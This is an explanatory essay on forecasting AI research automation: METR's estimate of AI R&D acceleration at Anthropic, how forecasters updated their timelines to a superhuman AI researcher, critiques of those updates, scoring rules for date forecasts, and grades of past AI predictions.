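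METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

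The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025 the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

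METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster using the report therefore relies on METR's judgment more than usual, especially for the 80% figure.

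### Why a doubling implies more than doubled researchers

Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Two calculations give about the same result. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a speed-up of 2^0.8, or 1.74x. Counting 80% of the gain above 1x in the 1.9x estimate gives 1.72x.

This may not sound like much, but it refers to the pace of AI progress as a whole, and researchers' labour is only one of the things that determine it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, worked through the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve both because companies use more computing power and because their software gets better. If only the software side speeds up, it has to speed up by more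 than the total:

software speed-up needed to double overall progress = 1 + 1 / (software's original share of progress)

If software originally supplied between half and two-thirds of progress, software must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Better software requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power stays on its old trend, speeding up software progress k times requires k² times as much effective labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps 10x for researchers, as if each lived through ten days for every day outside, though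 she stresses that it could be much more or less. She gets superintelligence within a year by naively extrapolating this acceleration.

Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 12x in informal polls. These polls are weaker confirmation than they seem, because METR treated them as very loose evidence and staff surveys of this kind probably overestimate how much AI helps.

### Keeping the simulations that matched

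Even Kokotajlo's model distribution from August, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026. To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's structure and input ranges and selected the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs gave a new distribution for the SAR with a median of February 2027.

The earlier example with 27 equally likely runs shows how such a filter works. Each run starts from a coding speed-up of 1.5x, 2x or 3x in mid-August 2026, doubles the surplus every 3, 5 or 8 months, and has one of three thresholds for the AC. Now suppose that somebody measures the speed-up in mid-November and finds that it is at least 4x. Only runs that started at 3x and doubled every 3 or 5 months get that far:

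| Runs kept | Number of runs | Median date for the AC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | May 2028 |
| At least 4x in November | 6 | August 2027 |
| Also at least 2.2x in the previous May | 3 | December 2027 |

The measurement changes the forecast even though it contains no direct information about the threshold or the doubling time. It shows that AI has come further, and it raises the probability of fast growth because fast-growing runs are more likely to have reached 4x.

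The May measurement of a 2.2x speed-up then moves the date four months later. It eliminates the runs that double every 3 months, which were at only 2x in May, and leaves the slower ones. If two runs are at the same level today, the one that was higher six months ago has been growing more slowly.

Something similar happened in the real model. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2x speed-up from AI in May 2026, the SAR moved later. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means the surplus grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. In the runs selected on the November figure alone, the surplus had typically grown even faster.

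The history of the acceleration matters as well as its current size. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If AI's help was already large by then, its present level is weaker evidence of explosive growth.

February 2027 was less than four months away when the group published, and there are good reasons to treat that date with caution. The filter removed more than 96% of Kokotajlo's runs. It kept those with unusual combinations of inputs that produced a high speed-up in November, and nobody had chosen those combinations because they were realistic. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. If that is wrong, the model got the right speed-up for the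 wrong reason, and its date for the SAR could be far too early. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error in its inputs and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

They also made simpler forecasts, most of which leave out any further acceleration from automation:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered on 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
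| Speed-up gained per point on the ECI keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

Agreement among these methods is less reassuring than it seems, since they depend heavily on data from one company during one year.

The authors' final medians for the SAR fell between May and November 2027, according to a secondary report, later than the filtered model's. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had not expected even the AC, an easier milestone than either, until November 2027.

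### Doubts about what caused the acceleration

The benchmark data have more than one possible explanation. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models started improving faster, by a similar factor, only a year later. Perhaps Anthropic was simply later to benefit from training models to reason. If so, the change would be a one-time increase in pace, with no reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

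dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and suspected a mixture of causes. Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and a line that allows for this jump then rises about 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading there is still an acceleration, but a more moderate one, and researchers using Mythos internally might explain part of it.

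METR already allows for some of this in its conclusion that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause, so nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to rule out from public data.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he calculates that twice the usual experimental computing power would speed up overall progress by 1.24x, even with no additional help from AI. He thinks Anthropic has almost certainly expanded its experimental computing power, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give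 them more of it. This possibility is missing from Cotra's calculation, which assumes that experimental computing power stayed on trend.

Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have become many times faster. In the model he uses, a team's output grows roughly with the square root of its size. If AI made each researcher 7x faster, a company should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers to keep its best AI, because the remaining one-fiftieth would produce about as much with the AI as the full staff without it. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject this trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that implies a speed-up of only 1.3x.

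This gives better evidence than asking people to name a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would sacrifice. But OpenAI's question compared new AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out GPT-5.2's own contribution. It also concerns a different company. The total speed-up is probably higher than 1.3x, as Tadepalli himself expects, but the survey can't show how much higher.

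Lifland and colleagues' straight-line forecast of a SAR by the end of 2027 doesn't depend on what caused the recent pace of progress. It requires only that this pace continue, even if automation never accelerates progress any further. The cause matters much more for what happens after a SAR. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore made a strong update towards earlier automation of AI research, but only a moderate one towards an explosive acceleration afterwards. He thinks the report rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would already have prevented a doubling, but a shortage could still become a problem later.

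Davidson adds that sceptics about AI's role can't just go back to their old forecasts. If AI labour did not cause the acceleration, progress was easier than people had thought, which is also a reason to expect more of it. Tadepalli's argument about TED-AI is stronger, because METR studied AI research at one company, and its findings have little bearing on whether a SAR could quickly master law, medicine or business, where data may be much harder to collect.

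Other responses in November were mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who gave a SAR in 2027 somewhat less than an even chance, worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But he also said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. On 20 November, METR released evidence from its own tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This fits the earlier dates, but rapid improvement alone doesn't show how much of it is due to AI.

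### What a 4% surprise means

A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result in the top 4% of their distribution about once in 25 forecasts. The AI Futures Project forecasts many quantities, and people mostly notice the forecasts that go wrong, so a single surprise of this size doesn't prove that the group's distributions were too narrow.

A result far above the median makes it more likely that the forecast distribution was too narrow. As an invented example, suppose the model's forecast for the November speed-up was a bell curve on the log scale, with a median of 1.2x and a 4% chance of 1.7x or more. A curve with the same median but twice the width would have given 1.7x or more a 19% chance. Someone who started out thinking the two widths equally likely would, after seeing a speed-up of 1.7x or more, be 83% confident in the wider one.

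That calculation assumes that the speed-up was at least 1.7x, but METR's estimate is very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x becomes roughly 1.2x to 2.4x. If we treat this range as an 80% interval for the measurement, the original model would have given about a 15% chance of METR reporting 1.7x or more, since a lower true value can produce a high estimate by luck. The confidence in the wider curve is then only about 62%. A forecaster who weighted the old model and the new estimate properly would put the true speed-up at a little under 1.4x. The case for a drastic revision therefore depends largely on how much one trusts METR's central estimate over the model, and the main reason to trust the estimate more is the redacted evidence.

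Some of the surprise was also avoidable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. A coherent forecaster who believed Anthropic's figure would have done much of the revising in September. One who didn't believe it should still have given some probability to an outside study confirming it, and so should have revised less when one did.

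The August forecasts were also wide mainly on the late side. Lifland and Brendan Halstead had allowed for unknown problems, which pushed their 90th percentiles decades into the future, while Kokotajlo had slightly narrowed his distribution. None of them gave more than a 10% chance of an AC before January 2027. Unknown errors in a model can make its dates too late as easily as too early, but after AI 2027, whose model had been too fast, the forecasters were mostly prepared for dates that were too early.

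## Scoring a forecast of a date

Forecaster A gives some probability to every date from next year to the 2040s and revises the forecast every few months. No single arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could prove A wrong outright, since A gave 26% to 2027 and the tail of the forecast includes 2040. But A has only 100 percentage points to distribute, so every point placed on 2040 is one fewer for 2027, and a scoring rule measures how well A placed them.

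### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters can expect their best average score only by reporting exactly what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives two strictly proper rules that suit forecasts of dates, and for both a lower score is better.

The logarithmic score uses only the height of the density curve at the date when the event happened:

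log score = −ln(density at the arrival date)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole cumulative curve. It compares the curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 on the arrival date, squares the gap between them at every date, and adds up the squares. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) gives an equivalent version that is easier to interpret:

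CRPS = average distance from the forecast's dates to the arrival date − half the average distance between two dates drawn at random from the forecast

For someone who names one date with complete certainty, the second term is zero, and the CRPS is simply the number of years by which they missed. (Their log score is infinite if they miss at all.) For a lognormal forecast with median wait m and an arrival after t years, *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2014) has an exact formula, where z = ln(t/m) / σ:

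CRPS = t × (2Φ(z) − 1) − 2m × e^(σ²/2) × (Φ(z − σ) + Φ(σ/√2) − 1)

Widening a forecast increases the half-spread that is subtracted, but it also increases the forecast's average distance from the truth. Vagueness is therefore not automatically rewarded. If the SAR arrives at the start of 2028, doubling A's sigma to 2 raises the half-spread from 1.9 to 14.0 years. It raises the average distance by more, from 2.6 to 15.9 years, so the score gets worse.

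The table gives both scores for two possible arrival dates. The third and fourth rows keep A's median but change the spread.

| Forecast | Log score, start of 2028 | Log score, start of 2032 | CRPS, start of 2028 | CRPS, start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.51 | 3.11 | 0.65 years | 2.00 years |
| B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.03 years | 1.33 years |
| A's median, sigma of 0.25 | 0.60 | 8.32 | 0.31 years | 3.10 years |
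| A's median, sigma of 2 | 2.18 | 3.47 | 1.88 years | 2.60 years |

The very wide forecast does worse than A's on both scores, whichever date turns out to be right. The narrow forecast comfortably beats A's if the SAR arrives close to the narrow forecast's median, but scores very badly if it doesn't.

The log score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If A's real uncertainty corresponds to a sigma of 1.0, A's expected log score is 2.23 when reporting that sigma, 2.55 when reporting a sigma of 2, and 8.34 when reporting a sigma of 0.25. The CRPS penalizes confident but wrong forecasts less severely than the log score does.

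### How little one arrival date reveals

A's density at the start of 2028 is 22 percentage points per year and B's is just under 15, so if the SAR arrives then, A's density is about 1.5 times B's. If it arrives at the start of 2032, B's density is about 1.5 times A's. In either case, someone who initially had no idea which forecaster was better should end up only 60% confident that it is the one with the higher density.

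More extreme dates would not help much. One density would be three times the other only if the SAR arrived before late November 2026 or not until about October 2041. If A's distribution is right, A will beat B's log score by 0.24 on average, so it would take about a dozen independent events of this kind to build up odds of 20 to 1 in A's favour, and the arrival of the first SAR is only one event.

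The CRPS seems to separate A and B more clearly when time is counted in years. A wins by 1.4 years if the SAR arrives at the start of 2028, and B wins by 0.7 years if it arrives at the start of 2032. A's margin is larger because counting in years puts B's long tail very far from an early arrival. On a scale of log-years, the two margins are almost equal. Changing the scale doesn't affect the gap between two forecasters' log scores, so the log score is the safer choice unless they have agreed on a scale beforehand.

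### Before the milestone arrives

While there is no SAR, nobody can read off a density at its arrival date. A forecaster can still get a provisional score from the probability they gave to its not having arrived yet:

log score so far = −ln(1 − chance of arrival by today)

No SAR had arrived by 5 December 2026. A had given that outcome a probability of 88% and B had given it 97%, so their provisional scores were 0.12 and 0.03. If none has arrived by the end of 2027, the scores will be 0.51 and 0.19. When one arrives, the ordinary log score will replace the provisional score.

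B therefore stays ahead until the SAR arrives, and only then can A take the lead. A fair comparison of forecasters has to include both milestones that are still open and milestones already reached, because using only the open ones tends to favour forecasters with late dates, and using only the reached ones tends to favour those with early dates.

The CRPS can also cover only the dates up to today. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) mentions versions that weight thresholds differently, and a forecaster can give all dates after today a weight of zero. If there is no SAR by the end of 2027, A's score would be about a month and B's less than a week. Neither provisional score depends on what forecasters think about later dates. Two people who each gave a 5% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 get the same provisional log score, even if one expects it in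 2028 and the other in 2090.

### When people dispute the arrival

The tests for these milestones are hypothetical, so people may not agree on when a SAR arrived, or whether it has. A similar disagreement has already arisen over a milestone in Anthropic's safety policy, for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress. The threshold is met if overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions.

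A dispute like this can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose some people say the SAR arrived at the start of 2028 and others say the start of 2030. A's density is 1.5 times B's at the first date, but B's is 1.1 times A's at the second. If everyone agrees only that it arrived between those dates, the fairest method is to score the probability each forecaster gave to the whole period. A gave it 29% and B gave it 26%, so they nearly tie.

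A forecasting question is better if it specifies in advance what evidence will settle it. The prediction-market question *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* concerned the mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. It required at least two reputable papers showing that an AI was the main solver, but not the institute's official recognition. If people disputed the solution, the organizers could wait for a consensus. AI solved one of these problems in September 2026, and Todd expects that formal validation could take several years, during which a question that depended on it would stay open.

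### Grading AI 2027's predictions

Forecasters who don't want to wait for a SAR can check predictions about the years leading up to it. The AI 2027 scenario makes many such predictions, including about benchmark scores, company revenues and computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting a while, measuring how fast events are following it, and speeding up or slowing down the rest of the forecast to match.

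For each quantity, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025, they put the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, lasts through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

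The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as predicted. Computing power mostly grew at the predicted pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run.

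Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

Changing only the averaging method could also move the result by ten or twenty percentage points. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and averaging all 15 would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly averaged the categories instead, because they are more uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

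The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world. It thought the most important prediction was how much AI speeds up AI research, where the pace was only 17%.

Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading, because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. To use invented numbers, suppose the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.20x to 1.30x, and the forecasters now think it rose from 1.12x to 1.22x. The rise is as large as they predicted. But measured from the old starting point of 1.20x, the speed-up has risen by only 0.02 of the predicted 0.10, so the pace is calculated as 20%.

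Second Thoughts was right that the most important quantity, AI's speed-up of research, had the worst score, but the score mostly reflected poor measurement. AI Futures Project told a reader that it wished it had better estimates of the speed-up. Nine months after the 17% grade, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The complaint about data centres is weaker, because averaging by category had already reduced their influence and giving them more weight would have raised the overall figure.

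In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Some of the rise may come from a change in what it graded. The group dropped its old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. Its largest error was now about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. A reader pointed out that public attention doesn't affect the speed of AI progress, and a member of the group agreed that perhaps they should have left that prediction out, which would have raised the estimated pace.

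These grades apply to one scenario, not to its authors' distributions. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, which implied less than half the scenario's pace. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was therefore faster than he had expected.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Another way to get more data is to compare groups of forecasters on questions that already have answers. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed about 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Many of his questions came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

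| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
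| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The misses in mathematics are enormous and hard to explain away. But the six questions are not independent, because four of them measure AI's ability in maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and one burst of progress would put results ahead of all four forecasts. The forecasters did fine on slower-moving questions. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. None of the six questions is about when AI research will be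 automated.

Todd mostly compares central estimates with outcomes, which leaves out how uncertain the forecasters were. He reports that the outcomes fell within his intervals for three of his own forecasts, and that the two misses both predicted much slower progress than occurred. A proper score would also depend heavily on the deadline in the question. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast gets a fairly good log score of 0.51, where lower is better, although the event came about 14 years before the deadline. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 2.66.

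He is generous to company leaders, saying that people would have done well to assume that anything the leaders predicted would happen in six months would take six to 18 months. At the upper end, the event comes only a year late, but the wait is three times as long as predicted.

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The incorrect ones included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code. The ledger deliberately collects the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be too bold, and it grades a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true.

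Such near misses are easier to judge when forecasters give probabilities. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false. He was wrong about the year, but his log score of 0.92 is a much smaller penalty than Todd received for giving a 7% chance to something that happened.

Other comparisons found smaller differences between groups. In a tournament on existential risks that began in 2022, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, for which such a rule works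 well. Todd's ranking of the groups may hold when progress is fast but not when it is slower.

### Whether to shift or widen

Forecasters whose recent errors nearly all run in one direction can move their whole distribution earlier, or they can keep its centre and make it wider. The choice has large effects. Here, A either cuts every wait by a third or increases sigma from 1.0 to 1.5:

| | A's original | Shifted | Widened |
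|---|---|---|---|
| Median | mid-2028 | about October 2027 | mid-2028 |
| Chance by the end of 2027 | 40% | 56% | 43% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 77% | 88% | 69% |
| 90th percentile | mid-2034 | summer 2031 | summer 2041 |

The case for shifting is strongest when the forecaster knows what went wrong. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate after that.

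An older forecasting model by Cotra had a similar problem. Scott Alexander explains, in a passage that a reader posted under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, that the model was close on spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. Widening the range for every input would have been a poor way to correct one bad estimate.

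The case for widening a distribution is that the direction of the errors can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. By August 2025, the very fast progress that Greenblatt had thought plausible for that year had not happened. Anyone who moved their forecast to a later date because of such results moved it the wrong way, just before the surprises of 2026.

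Over longer periods, the errors may balance out. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at milestones that 352 experts had forecast in 2016. The experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Their 90% intervals were wide enough to cover errors in either direction, so only one milestone fell outside them, about as many as expected.

A forecaster should shift the inputs that the errors directly measure, such as today's speed-up or the recent growth rate, and widen the distribution toward both earlier and later dates to account for whatever remains unexplained. How much to shift also depends on how old the current forecast is. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's members moved their dates earlier. Moving them again because forecasts from 2025 had been too slow would count much of the same evidence twice.
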